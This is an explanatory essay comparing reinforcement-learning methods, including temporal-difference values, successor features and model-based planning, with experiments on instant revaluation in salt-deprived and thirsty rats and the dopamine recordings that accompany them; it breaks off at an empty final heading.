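# Successor features and general value functions compared with instant revaluation in animals

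## Why a single stored value is slow to change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number for each result and gradually comes to favour whatever brings higher numbers. The usual agent summarises its experience as one number per situation or action. Some agents store more, including general value functions, which are learned predictions of how much of a chosen signal, such as battery charge or bumps against a wall, lies ahead. Successor features are a set of such predictions, used with a list of weights, one for each thing predicted. Changing the weights changes what the agent prefers, with no further training.

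Animals can adjust to new rewards in a way that resembles what agents with successor features do. Rats that have encountered a cue only alongside disgustingly salty water will approach that cue when their bodies are short of sodium. Psychologists call a change in how much an outcome is worth to an animal revaluation, or devaluation when the worth falls. In instant revaluation, the animal responds differently to a cue or an action before it has experienced the outcome at its new worth. The resemblance interests neuroscientists, who want to know what a brain stores, and people who build agents, who might be able to edit a system's motives if its preferences are stored in a short list of weights. How much of the resemblance is real depends on details, starting with how an ordinary agent uses a single stored value.

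### Reward, policy and value

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in terms of a few parts. Reward is a single number that the agent receives at each time step, and the agent's sole objective is to collect as much of it as possible over the long run. This number is distinct from the object or event that earns it. In one example, a robot that picks up empty soda cans gets +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can be a simple lookup table or require a long search.

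Rewards often arrive late, so the agent has to add them up over time. It normally counts later rewards for less, which is called discounting. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later, and 0.81 a step after that. A value function is a learned prediction of this discounted total from a given situation or action, assuming the agent follows a particular policy from then on. The agent chooses actions based more on these values than on immediate rewards, and a situation that gives no reward can still have a high value because rewards reliably follow it.

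The agent could learn its values by waiting to see how everything turned out and then averaging. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After each step it makes this correction:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γ V(S′) − V(S)]

S is the situation the agent has just left, S′ is the one it has reached, R is the reward it received on the way, γ is the discount, and α is a fraction that sets how far one experience moves the stored value. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old prediction and one based on slightly more information, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction from the new situation. Sutton and Barto illustrate the rule with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes she is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. She can revise her original estimate upwards before she gets home, because she now expects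 the drive to take 50 minutes. The same rule works for actions, with the value of pressing a lever, for example, in place of V(S).

Mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy and a small enough α, the method settles on the right values on average. It also has some biological support. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light came on. Many of these neurons fired at the juice early in training and at the light later. In a follow-up task, their firing fell below its resting level when an expected drop of juice failed to come. A temporal-difference error behaves the same way. The match is imperfect, because when juice arrives early, the simplest version of the formula produces a dip at the usual time that the neurons don't show.

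### Two levers

An agent has two levers. One leads to a tray where it gets salty water, and the other to a tray where it gets juice. Pressing a lever gives no reward, and the liquid arrives one step later. Salty water has a reward of −1 and juice 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. A trainer makes the agent press each lever many times. The agent learns values of −1 for the salt tray and 0.5 for the juice tray. The levers are one step earlier, so their values settle at −0.9 and 0.45. From then on the agent always chooses the lever with the higher value, so it presses for juice.

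When salt becomes worth 2, the correct value of the salt lever rises to 1.8, four times that of the juice lever. The salt lever's stored value stays at −0.9, because only a prediction error can change it and the agent has to press that lever to get one. The agent therefore keeps choosing juice indefinitely, and each choice confirms the juice lever's correct stored value of 0.45.

Agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck even when nothing changes. Sutton and Barto tested one on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten levers each, and it found the best lever in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best lever were disappointing and it never tried that lever again.

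The textbook solution is exploration. If the agent chooses at random between two levers on one trial in ten, it presses the salt lever about once in twenty trials. With α at 0.5, the first press raises the value of the salt tray from −1 to 0.5 but leaves the lever at −0.9, because the lever's correction used the tray's old value. The second press raises the lever to about −0.23, the third to 0.45, and the fourth to 0.96, the first value above that of the juice lever. Those four presses take about eighty trials on average. Each extra step between action and outcome would delay the change by at least one more visit. Variants of the rule that correct several steps at once shorten this delay, but the agent still has to press the lever.

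A more promising fix, which Sutton and Barto's framework permits, is to include the agent's bodily condition in its description of the situation. The agent would then keep one set of values for when it has enough salt and another for when it is short. This works well once the agent has experienced both conditions, but when its first shortage begins, the second set still holds the designer's initial values. If those are zeros, the agent has to guess again and cannot use what it learned about juice. A neural network that generalized between conditions would avoid starting from nothing, but it would probably carry over the dislike of salt too.

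A stored value of −0.9 could come from something mildly unpleasant one step after the press or something worse further off, and it doesn't record that salt was involved. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a modelling paper on how people and animals choose, describes this kind of learning as discarding information about the specific outcomes of actions. When the value of salt changes, the agent therefore cannot tell which of its stored values involved salt.

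### A model, or a store of outcomes

One remedy is to keep a model of what leads to what and work out the consequences at the moment of choice. The lever agent would store separately that the salt lever leads to salt and that salt is worth −1. If the worth of salt changes to 2, the agent computes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on its very next choice. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two successive forks and four goal boxes, where going left and then right leads to the best box, worth 4. An experimenter then places the rat directly in that box, where it now finds only 1. A rat that plans with a model can switch to going right twice, for a reward of 3, without running the maze again. A rat with stored values would have to run the maze, possibly many times, before its choice at the first fork changed. Researchers call choice by stored values model-free and choice by working out consequences model-based.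 Model-based choice takes more computation. In *Predictive representations*, a review of the middle ground between the two, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of simulated futures an agent needs for a straightforward estimate grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports that many neuroscientists therefore believe the brain saves effort by relying partly on stored values.

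The other remedy is to store predictions of outcomes without their worth, and bring in the worth only when choosing. In the lever problem, the agent would store how much salt and how much juice to expect from each lever and multiply by what each is worth today. Peter Dayan proposed the original version, the successor representation, in 1993. It stores predictions of future visits to each situation, which the agent learns with the same temporal-difference rule, using visits in place of reward. Choosing then takes little more computation than looking up a single value, because the agent has no simulation to run. Carvalho and colleagues describe such predictions as stored answers to certain questions about the future. The drawback is that the agent has quick answers only to those questions. The answers also assume a particular policy, so they are only a first guess if a new worth calls for behaviour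 quite unlike what the agent was doing when it learned them.

The two remedies give different results when the levers' outcomes change rather than the worth of salt. Suppose a technician swaps the pipes, and the agent learns of this at the trays without pressing either lever. A planner revises the link from tray to liquid and gives the salt lever its correct new value of 0.45. An agent with stored outcome predictions corrects what it expects at the trays, but it still predicts salt from the lever and so still computes −0.9. It has to press the lever again, just as the agent with a single stored value does. Experimenters call a change in worth reward revaluation and a change in what leads to what transition revaluation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which participants learn two chains of stimuli, and the experimenters then swap either the rewards at the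 ends or the last links.

### What animals might be doing

The classic evidence that animals use more than single stored values comes from a 1981 devaluation experiment by Adams and Dickinson, which Sutton and Barto recount. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected one group with nausea-inducing lithium chloride. After three such sessions, the injected rats refused the pellets. A day later, the experimenters returned the lever, disconnected from the dispenser. The injected rats pressed it significantly less than the others from the start. Since no pellets came, they could not have been relearning the lever's value as they pressed.

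A year later, however, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 hardly changed. Long practice seemed to have turned pressing into a habit that, like a single stored value, was slow to change. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that animals use both stored values and instant revaluation, act on whichever is more reliable at the time, and rely more on stored values as they gain experience.

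Neither result establishes what the less practised rats had stored. The experimenters changed only the value of the pellets, and Carvalho and colleagues observe that an animal with stored outcome predictions would pass such a test as easily as one with a full model. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, applies the candidates' differing predictions to a person who has eaten their fill of the treat that usually rewards them. Model-free control predicts no change in responding until the person has had the treat again and found it less rewarding. Model-based control predicts an immediate change. The successor representation predicts an immediate change for well-practised sequences of behaviour but not for recently altered ones.

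Recordings of dopamine complicate the simple account based on Schultz's monkeys. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, taught male rats that a cue meant food, then devalued the food by letting the rats eat until they were full. Dopamine release at the cue dropped quickly with no further pairing of cue and food, whereas a single stored value for the cue should not have changed. *Reward Bases*, a modelling paper, likewise argues that standard temporal-difference learning cannot explain similar shifts in dopamine and behaviour. However, every laboratory rat has been full before and has eaten while full, so these animals may have drawn on that earlier experience.

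Neither remedy by itself explains how an animal could know what a reward is worth in a bodily state it has never been in. The lever example simply assumed the new value of salt, 2, and both the planner and the agent with stored outcomes used it. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment learned the pellets' new value by getting sick after eating them, and the rat in the maze learned the new value in its case by visiting the box. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, stored values and model-based predictions both often assume that a reward will be about as good in future as it was in the past. A rat's first salt shortage is the obvious place to look for an exception.

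Sutton and Barto treat the value function as the immediate motive of an agent that chooses by value. On that view, when an engineer edits the reward of a single-value agent, its motive changes only after it has the right experiences, and the lever example shows that it may never have them. If the agent stored outcomes and their worth separately, the edit would take effect at its next choice. The open questions are which of these arrangements animals have, including how a new bodily need sets the worth of an outcome, and whether a machine built the same way would have motives that people could change by changing a few numbers.

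## Salt-deprived rats and a cue they had learned to avoid

Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but when their bodies lose sodium, they seek it out and drink large amounts. Physiologists call this change salt appetite. In *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how bodily needs affect the brain's dopamine system, Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) report that animals that have never encountered a concentrated sodium solution drink it avidly as soon as they run short of sodium. Because ordinary laboratory food contains plenty of salt, experimenters can create a need that an adult rat has presumably never felt, which they can't do with hunger.

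Since the 1960s, researchers have tested whether this new liking for salt spreads to cues associated with it. Krieckhaus and Wolf reported in 1968 that sodium loss made rats press more on a lever they associated with salt. Fudim found in 1978 that depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had earlier been paired with salt, and other experimenters saw rats return to places where they had encountered it. In most of these studies, the cue had meant little to the rats beforehand. A rat may return to such a cue only because it is looking for a way to end its distress, even if the cue itself has not become attractive. These studies also left open whether need could overturn a strong learned dislike.

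### The Dead Sea experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 female rats with a thin tube into the mouth so that they could deliver a liquid the rats would never have drunk by choice. A metal lever slid out of the chamber wall with a sound, and a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution followed, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and 17 per cent sucrose followed. No liquid followed a third lever. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did, so this was Pavlovian learning rather than instrumental learning, in which the animal's own action brings the outcome.

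The rats soon approached and nibbled the sucrose lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall while it was extended.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide, which makes the body shed sodium, and deoxycorticosterone, a steroid hormone. Together the two drugs mimic the brain's signals of a severe sodium shortage. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, though that figure is inflated because they had previously kept away from it. Their behaviour towards the sucrose lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Over 80 per cent of the rats also licked their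 lips or paws near the end of the salt lever's presentations, as rats do when they taste something pleasant.

The experimenters let the rats taste the salt again only at this point. The rats showed signs of pleasure at the taste 40 times as often as on any earlier day, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. If the lever's new attraction had been a first step in gradual learning, these pleasant tastes should have made the lever more attractive, but its attraction did not change. Five days later, after the rats had had free access to salt, the lever had lost much but not all of its attraction. This result is less informative, because the rats already had long experience of disgusting salt in their normal state.

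The sample was small, at 12 rats. The main comparison has eight error degrees of freedom, whereas a simple before-and-after test of all 12 would have eleven, so it either left out some animals or split them into groups. But other tests used all 12, and the reversal appeared in essentially every rat.

In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge stained the brain for Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. One group encountered the salt lever during its first sodium need, another was in need without the lever, a third tasted salt while in need, and a fourth had normal sodium. Fos rose most in the group with both the need and the lever. Compared with the normal group, it rose by 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the dopamine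 neurons. Need alone raised Fos less and in fewer places. Several of these comparisons appear to be based on about seven rats each, and the rise in orbitofrontal cortex, an area often linked to judging outcomes, was not statistically significant. No group seems to have encountered the salt lever with normal sodium, so the Fos data alone cannot show that the lever had no effect without the need.

### What the rats could not have learned

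When the rats first approached the salt lever, they had only ever found the strong salt disgusting. This rules out relearning as an explanation, along with agents that store one value per cue or a separate set of values for each bodily condition. General excitement would not explain why the rats ignored the third lever. Robinson and Berridge concede that training with the sucrose lever may have taught the rats that levers are worth approaching, which could have contributed to their approach to the salt lever.

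It is harder to establish whether the need was really new. Robinson and Berridge infer this from the rats' diet and did not measure it. A rat could have run slightly short of sodium earlier in life, perhaps after an illness, and found its food a little tastier. It might then have generalized from a mild need to a severe one. It would have had to generalize a long way, from slightly better food to a solution that had made it recoil at every tasting, and then to a lever that had only ever signaled that solution. A learner that generalizes broadly could still do part of this. Rearing rats under continuous sodium monitoring would be a cleaner test.

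The immediate drinking that Hsu and colleagues describe makes the objection less pressing, because it suggests that rats evolved to find salt pleasant when they need sodium and do not have to learn this. An innate response to salt does not explain how the value of a metal lever changed too.

### Adjusting a stored value

One explanation keeps the stored value and changes it at the moment of use. It comes from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which appeared four years before the lever experiment and of which Berridge was a co-author. Incentive salience is the pull of a cue, the quality that makes an animal approach it and work for what it predicts. Berridge and his colleagues call this "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the outcome itself. On their account, learning supplies the cue's stored value and the current state of the body and brain scales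 it. For a cue S, followed by situation S′:

Ṽ(S) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(S′)

Ṽ(S) is how strongly the cue attracts the animal at this moment, r is the learned reward directly associated with the cue, and γV(S′) is the discounted stored value of whatever comes next. The formula adds κ (kappa), a positive number representing the bodily state, and r̃ is the rule for combining κ with r. When the state is the same as in training, κ = 1 and the formula gives the ordinary temporal-difference value. Appetite raises κ above 1, and fullness lowers it.

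Multiplying r by κ works for a hungry rat and a food cue, but it cannot explain the response to the salt lever, because a positive multiplier cannot make a negative value positive. In the model's simulation of an unpleasant outcome, the learned value settles at −1.3. With κ at 5, multiplying gives −6.5, so a rat in need of salt would flee the lever faster than before.

The model therefore has a second rule for reversals, r + log κ. With κ = 5, the natural logarithm is about 1.6, so the cue's value becomes about 0.3 and the rat approaches. The value becomes positive once κ passes about 3.7. Multiplying by a negative number would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of the outcomes. If three strengths of salt are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting solution the best, whereas adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1 and keeps the mildest on top. According to the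 paper, real reversals often keep the order. After a meal turns an animal against a whole group of foods, its old favourite tends to be the least bad.

The equation reproduces the result but does little to explain it. It has no rule for computing κ from the amount of sodium in the blood, so a modeller picks a value large enough to reverse the sign. The modeller also chooses between multiplying and adding based on whether the sign changed.

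A deeper difficulty is that κ has to be large for the salt lever but stay at 1 for the other two. The model allows for this with a separate κ for each appetite, which applies to that appetite's outcomes and their cues. But to apply the right κ, the brain has to know that this lever leads to salt, and a single stored value doesn't include that information.

### Predicting the taste

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) made this point against Berridge's own earlier model. They argued that the κ equation works only if the animal knows which outcome is coming, can separate the immediate reward from the rest of the stored total, and knows which situation comes next. An animal that can do all this has a model of what leads to what. Researchers had mostly assumed that Pavlovian responses relied only on stored values and that only deliberate action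 used models. Dayan and Berridge proposed that Pavlovian responses can be model-based too.

Cut down to a single step, their proposal is that a cue's value is the probability of each outcome after the cue, times what that outcome is worth in the present bodily state m:

V(cue, m) = Σ P(outcome | cue) × r(outcome, m)

Sodium loss changes m, which changes the value of saltiness, r(salt, m). The learned link from lever to salt does not change. The salt lever's value therefore changes at once, while the sucrose lever's value stays the same, without a κ that has to be applied to the right cue.

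This solves the problem of aim but doesn't explain r(salt, depleted). These rats had only bad memories of strong salt, so its new value has to come from outside the learned model. The best candidate is the inborn mechanism that makes salt taste good to a depleted animal. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still revalued what they had learned when a new salt appetite set in. Hsu and colleagues report that decerebrate rats, whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected from the brainstem, show none of the usual behavioural responses to sodium loss. The mechanism therefore seems to need parts of the forebrain below the cortex, but not elaborate planning in the cortex.

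The model may be very simple. Dayan and Berridge revive Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue comes to evoke some of the sensory qualities of what it predicts. If the lever evokes a faint version of saltiness, sodium need will change the rat's response to the lever in the same way it changes the response to the taste, without any search through possible futures. The lip- and paw-licking fits this well, but signs of pleasure were about six times as frequent at the real taste as at the lever, so the substitution was far from complete.

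A store of predicted outcomes, such as the successor representation, would produce the same reversal, so neither the lever experiment nor the pellet experiment can distinguish it from a full model. A later model, *Reward Bases*, simulates the reversal by storing separate values for different needs.

The κ equation and a full planner can give different values for the first cue in a chain. Suppose one cue leads to a second, which leads to a reward of 1, with a discount of 0.9 and a bodily change that doubles the reward's worth. Both methods value the second cue at 2. The full planner values the first cue at 1.8, but the κ equation leaves it at 0.9 because κ changes only the reward that comes directly after a cue, and everything later keeps its old stored value. Dayan and Berridge therefore treat the equation as a shortcut that plans one step ahead and uses stored values beyond that.

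*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports an experiment of this kind, with sucrose as the reward and amphetamine in place of a bodily need. Rats learned that one cue led to a second, which led to sucrose. The experimenters gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month, and then recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals from the nucleus accumbens, with and without a fresh dose. The drug treatments strengthened the response to the second cue most, as the one-step equation predicts. Dayan and Berridge mention related findings in which revaluing an outcome quickly changed responses to the cue next to it but had less effect on a cue further back. However, amphetamine is a poor substitute for sodium need, and the sucrose was pleasant throughout, so the drug experiment tests only the multiplying version of κ. A better test would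 present two cues in sequence before the concentrated salt.

The model-based account also has a weakness, because some cues do not adjust. After long training, a food cue can still spur an animal to work for food that experimenters have since made repellent. The usual explanation is that a stored value has taken over. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the animal's prediction may instead have become less specific, changing from one particular food to something like "tasty food", so that making the one food repellent would not affect it. This is plausible, but it lets the account fit both cues that change and cues that don't. They acknowledge that it makes model-based control harder to tell apart from control by stored values, and propose some experiments that might distinguish them. They also admit that nobody had yet written a full algorithm for their proposal.

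In several studies where rats had to act to get salt, sodium deprivation did not change their behaviour until they had tasted salt while deprived.

### Dopamine at the taste and at the cue

Most dopamine recordings in sodium-depleted rats concern the taste of salt, so they are not direct evidence about the lever experiment. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error when salt reaches the tongue is R + γV(S′) − V(S). If sodium need turns R from negative to positive, the error changes on the first taste, even if every stored value stays the same. An ordinary single-value agent would show this change as long as its reward depended on the state of its body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes such an agent, a standard learner with an added drive that tracks how far the body is from balance.

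When the lever appears, no salt has arrived, so R is zero and the error depends on the lever's stored value, which is still negative. A positive dopamine response to the lever before the rats taste salt again would be evidence of instant revaluation, but a positive response to the salt itself would not.

Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of six rats, using a protein that glows when the cells are active. The same five-second tone came before sucrose, on three-quarters of trials, and salt, on the rest, so it did not signal which liquid was coming. With normal sodium, the neurons' activity rose for sucrose and fell below its resting level for salt. A day after an injection of furosemide, which depletes sodium, salt produced larger peaks than sucrose, and the rats licked for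 it vigorously. The depleted rats also licked slightly more during the tone on both kinds of trial. The experiment shows that the dopamine response to the taste of salt reverses, but it was not designed to test a salt cue.

Work by Verharen and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that dopamine drives salt appetite. When they blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, salt-depleted rats showed the same appetite for salt as before. Silencing the whole region reduced the rats' salt drinking but didn't abolish it, although it almost stopped them drinking water. They concluded that dopamine neurons detect the change in how salt tastes, and that the change itself must arise elsewhere. Dopamine could still matter for approaching a lever, though, since that is a different behaviour from drinking.

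A July 2026 preprint by Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues, *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, examines the opposite change, as the need for salt is met. They infused salt solution into rats' mouths while measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The infusions prompted appetitive behaviour only in sodium-depleted rats, and this behaviour faded during the session only in those given the stronger of two solutions. Dopamine release followed a similar pattern. In the rats that reached satiation, both dropped sharply, dopamine just before behaviour, and only after the infusions had replaced about as much sodium as a depleted rat typically loses. Dopamine may therefore help switch the behaviour off, but an earlier signal from the body could have lowered dopamine first and behaviour slightly later. The experiment had no separate cue,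 and the reward term alone could account for the falling response to the taste.

Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) did separate the taste from its predictor, and their result poses a problem for any account that makes dopamine central to the lever experiment. They too measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while sodium depletion changed the appeal of a strong salt solution. The response to the taste changed with the rats' sodium state without any prior experience. The response to the cue appeared only after extensive experience of salt as something good, and then came and went with the rats' need. A temporal-difference learner that represents its bodily state as part of its situation would behave in much this way. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* found a similar pattern with food. Dopamine responses to food cues adjusted quickly after rats had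 eaten their fill of one food, but did so through experience.

However, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes an earlier experiment from Berridge's laboratory in which rats learned that one tone predicted a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater and another predicted sucrose. While the rats had normal sodium levels, their ventral pallidum neurons fired strongly only to the sucrose tone. When the rats first needed sodium, and before they had tasted the salt again, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sucrose tone. Rats cannot walk up to a tone that fills the whole chamber, so approach movements are unlikely to have caused the firing.

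The pallidum therefore responded immediately to a salt cue where Cone and colleagues would expect no dopamine response to it. Both can be true if the reversal reaches the pallidum by a route that does not need a dopamine burst. Dayan and Berridge had taken the Fos in the ventral tegmental area as a sign that dopamine carries model-based evaluations, but Fos builds up too slowly to show when a neuron fired, and the area also contains cells that make no dopamine. Measuring dopamine release at the salt lever's first appearance, in rats trained like Robinson and Berridge's, would show whether the reversal involves dopamine.

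## Rats that must taste an outcome before they change

The rats' first sodium need changed their response to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in that state. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that other new needs can leave behaviour unchanged until the animal has tasted the outcome in that state. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, so a rat that worked out the consequences should have favoured the lever. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

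In another version, the rats first received occasional pellets and sugar water in sessions without a lever or chain, some while hungry and others while thirsty. All of them then learned to press the lever and pull the chain while hungry, and took the final test while thirsty. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk it only while hungry still had no preference. Psychologists call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to experience an outcome in a new bodily state before it changes how much it works for that outcome.

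### Knowing the outcome but not its worth

In early drinking sessions without a lever, the rats learned what sugar water is like when they are thirsty. They later learned that the lever produced it, and combined the two at the test. A single stored value for the lever could not produce this result, because both groups had pressed the lever only while hungry. Separate stored values for hunger and thirst would also fail, because no rat had ever pressed the lever while thirsty. The rats seem to have stored what the lever produced separately from how good it was, as an agent with a model or with stored outcome predictions would. The unprepared rats had not learned how good sugar water is to a thirsty animal. An inborn mechanism seems to supply the new value for strong salt, but these rats had to learn the value of sugar water by drinking it.

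Illness works in a similar way. When Balleine and Dickinson paired sucrose with illness, only the rats that tasted the sucrose again afterwards worked less for it. This is consistent with the 1981 pellet experiment, because those rats ate the pellets and fell ill three times, so they had tasted the pellets again after the first illness, before the lever returned. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

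Shipley and Colwill reported an exception in 1996, when thirsty rats favoured the sugar-water response without ever having drunk sugar water while thirsty. Their solution was weaker than Dickinson and Balleine's, who got the same result when they diluted their own. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water to a rat, and every rat has drunk water when thirsty. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily experimenters can overlook relevant experience, which is also a concern in the salt experiments.

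A change from thirst to hunger also altered rats' choices without special preparation. The rats learned one response for sucrose solution and another for saline while thirsty, and favoured the sucrose response as soon as they were hungry. This fits the theory only if earlier meals had already taught the rats what sugar is worth to a hungry animal.

### The lever and the food flap

In a 1992 study, Balleine changed how hungry rats were between training and testing, and found that this affected two responses in the same chamber differently. The rats pressed a lever for food, then walked to a dispenser and pushed open a flap to get it. Rats trained while very hungry and tested while full, with no food coming, pressed the lever often but did not open the flap. Rats trained while well fed and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. None of these rats had experienced the food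 in the state in which they were tested.

Flap opening therefore adjusted to the new state at once and lever pressing did not, although the rats had learned both responses to get the same food. Perhaps the flap smelled of food, which put off full rats. In 1995 the experimenters studied the difference more systematically and found that previous experience of the food in the new state mattered a little for responses just before eating and more for responses earlier in the sequence.

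Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the lever result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995). Rats trained while hungry pressed less when full only if they had eaten the pellets while full between training and test. The size of this effect depended on how much lever training the rats had received.

### Pressing for salt that came from elsewhere

A need for salt can make rats press a lever more without any such tasting, which seems to contradict the sugar-water result. In *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning* (1983), Dickinson and Nicholas trained thirsty rats to press a lever for either a sodium solution or one without sodium. They then disconnected the lever and gave the rats a sodium appetite. The rats that had worked for sodium pressed faster than the others. Depriving the rats of food or water produced no such difference,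 so the effect was specific to sodium appetite.

The later experiments tested whether the rats pressed because they had learned that pressing produced salt. In simplified form, one group got salt water by pressing, while plain water arrived at other times without a press. For the other group, pressing produced plain water and the salt water arrived without a press. Both groups received the same amount of each. When the experimenters induced a salt appetite and stopped all deliveries, the two groups pressed at the same rate. The salt appetite still raised their pressing, and raised it more in rats that had received more salt during training.

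So the increase depended on having met salt in that chamber, whether or not the lever had produced it. Most likely, the chamber itself had become a cue for salt, so being there excited the rats when they needed salt, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. The lever pressing that Krieckhaus and Wolf saw in 1968 may have the same explanation. Finding no difference cannot rule out a small contribution from what the rats had learned about the lever, but it removes the best evidence that rats adjust an action aimed at salt the first time they need it.

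### Three explanations

Dayan and Berridge suggest that whether a rat must taste an outcome before it changes depends on whether it is responding to a cue or choosing an action. When an animal chooses an action by its consequences, it may value each outcome by its memory of how that outcome tasted. A rat that has drunk sugar water only while hungry has no memory of how good it is when thirsty, so a model of what the lever produces does not help it. The response to the salt cue must have depended on something other than the remembered value of salt.

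If that is right, one taste in the new state should be enough, wherever it happens, and the delay between response and outcome should not matter. The flap is awkward for this account because opening it is a learned action. Rats may approach a place where food arrives much as they approach a cue, whether or not the approach earns them anything. But without an independent test, accepting this explanation means deciding which responses are Pavlovian by looking at which ones adjust.

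Some pharmacological evidence supports treating the two as separate processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The drug stopped a cue from increasing either the rats' approach to the reward or their work for it. Incentive learning depended on dopamine in a different way. This difference shows that the processes are distinct, but it does not show that one governs responses to cues and the other governs actions.

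Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain to learn how to control the motives of future AI systems, proposed in 2024 that whether an animal can revalue an outcome instantly depends instead on how far away the outcome is. On his account, the brain learns a general estimate of how well things are going, which is close to the value function of reinforcement learning, and also specific bodily predictions, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem assign value to the specific predictions according to the body's present needs, so a new need changes that value at once. The specific predictions weaken quickly as the time and number of steps before the outcome increase, while the general estimate extends much further back from the outcome.

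Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a specific prediction loses half its strength for every second between a response and its outcome, and the general estimate loses 5 per cent. If a rat takes five seconds after pressing the lever to walk to the dispenser, open the flap and drink, the specific prediction has 3 per cent of its strength at the moment of pressing and the general estimate has 77 per cent. Pressing then depends almost entirely on the general estimate, which is based on past experience and so changes only after the rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty. At the flap, the sugar water is about a second away, so the specific prediction still has half its strength.

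The salt lever came out eight seconds before the salt, but the lever and its sound stayed the same until the salt arrived. Byrnes argues that a rat therefore responds to the lever's first appearance much as it would to the last moment before the squirt, so the delay need not make the lever a counterexample. The results of Dickinson and Nicholas also fit, because the chamber was present whenever salt arrived, whereas the rats pressed several seconds earlier.

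Byrnes's explanation and Dayan and Berridge's predict different results in experiments that none of these studies ran. If a few seconds of silence separated the salt lever from the salt, Byrnes would expect a weaker reversal. Dayan and Berridge's account, which is based on cues and actions, gives no reason to expect one, provided the rats had learned the connection. If a press squirted salt straight into the rat's mouth, Byrnes would expect pressing to change the first time the rat needed salt. Dayan and Berridge's account suggests that the rat would first have to taste the salt in its new state.

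Byrnes is not certain that delay explains everything. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in people seem to reach quite far ahead. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy at the idea of eating more, even from a distance. Byrnes also allows that the results for salt and sugar water may differ simply because they are different outcomes, or that the salt rats may have been generalizing from mild shortages earlier in life. Delay also doesn't easily explain why rats adjusted instantly when switched from thirst to hunger, since the delay there was presumably no shorter than in the experiments where rats failed to adjust.

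The third explanation is habit. After enough practice, pressing itself becomes attractive, and the rat no longer needs to have the outcome in mind. Tasting the outcome at its new value should then not change how much the rat presses. Overtrained rats, such as the most practised ones in Adams's 1982 study, do press as much as rats whose outcome has kept its value, even after directly experiencing the change.

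Habit does not explain the original sugar-water result, however, because those rats changed their behaviour once they had drunk sugar water while thirsty, which a habit would not allow. Nor does it easily explain why the same rats kept pressing the lever but left the flap alone, since they had practised both throughout training. An animal that ignores a change in an outcome's value may therefore be acting from habit, or it may know which outcome is coming but lack the experience that sets its value. Testing the animal again after it has tasted the outcome distinguishes these explanations.

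### Dopamine after a full meal

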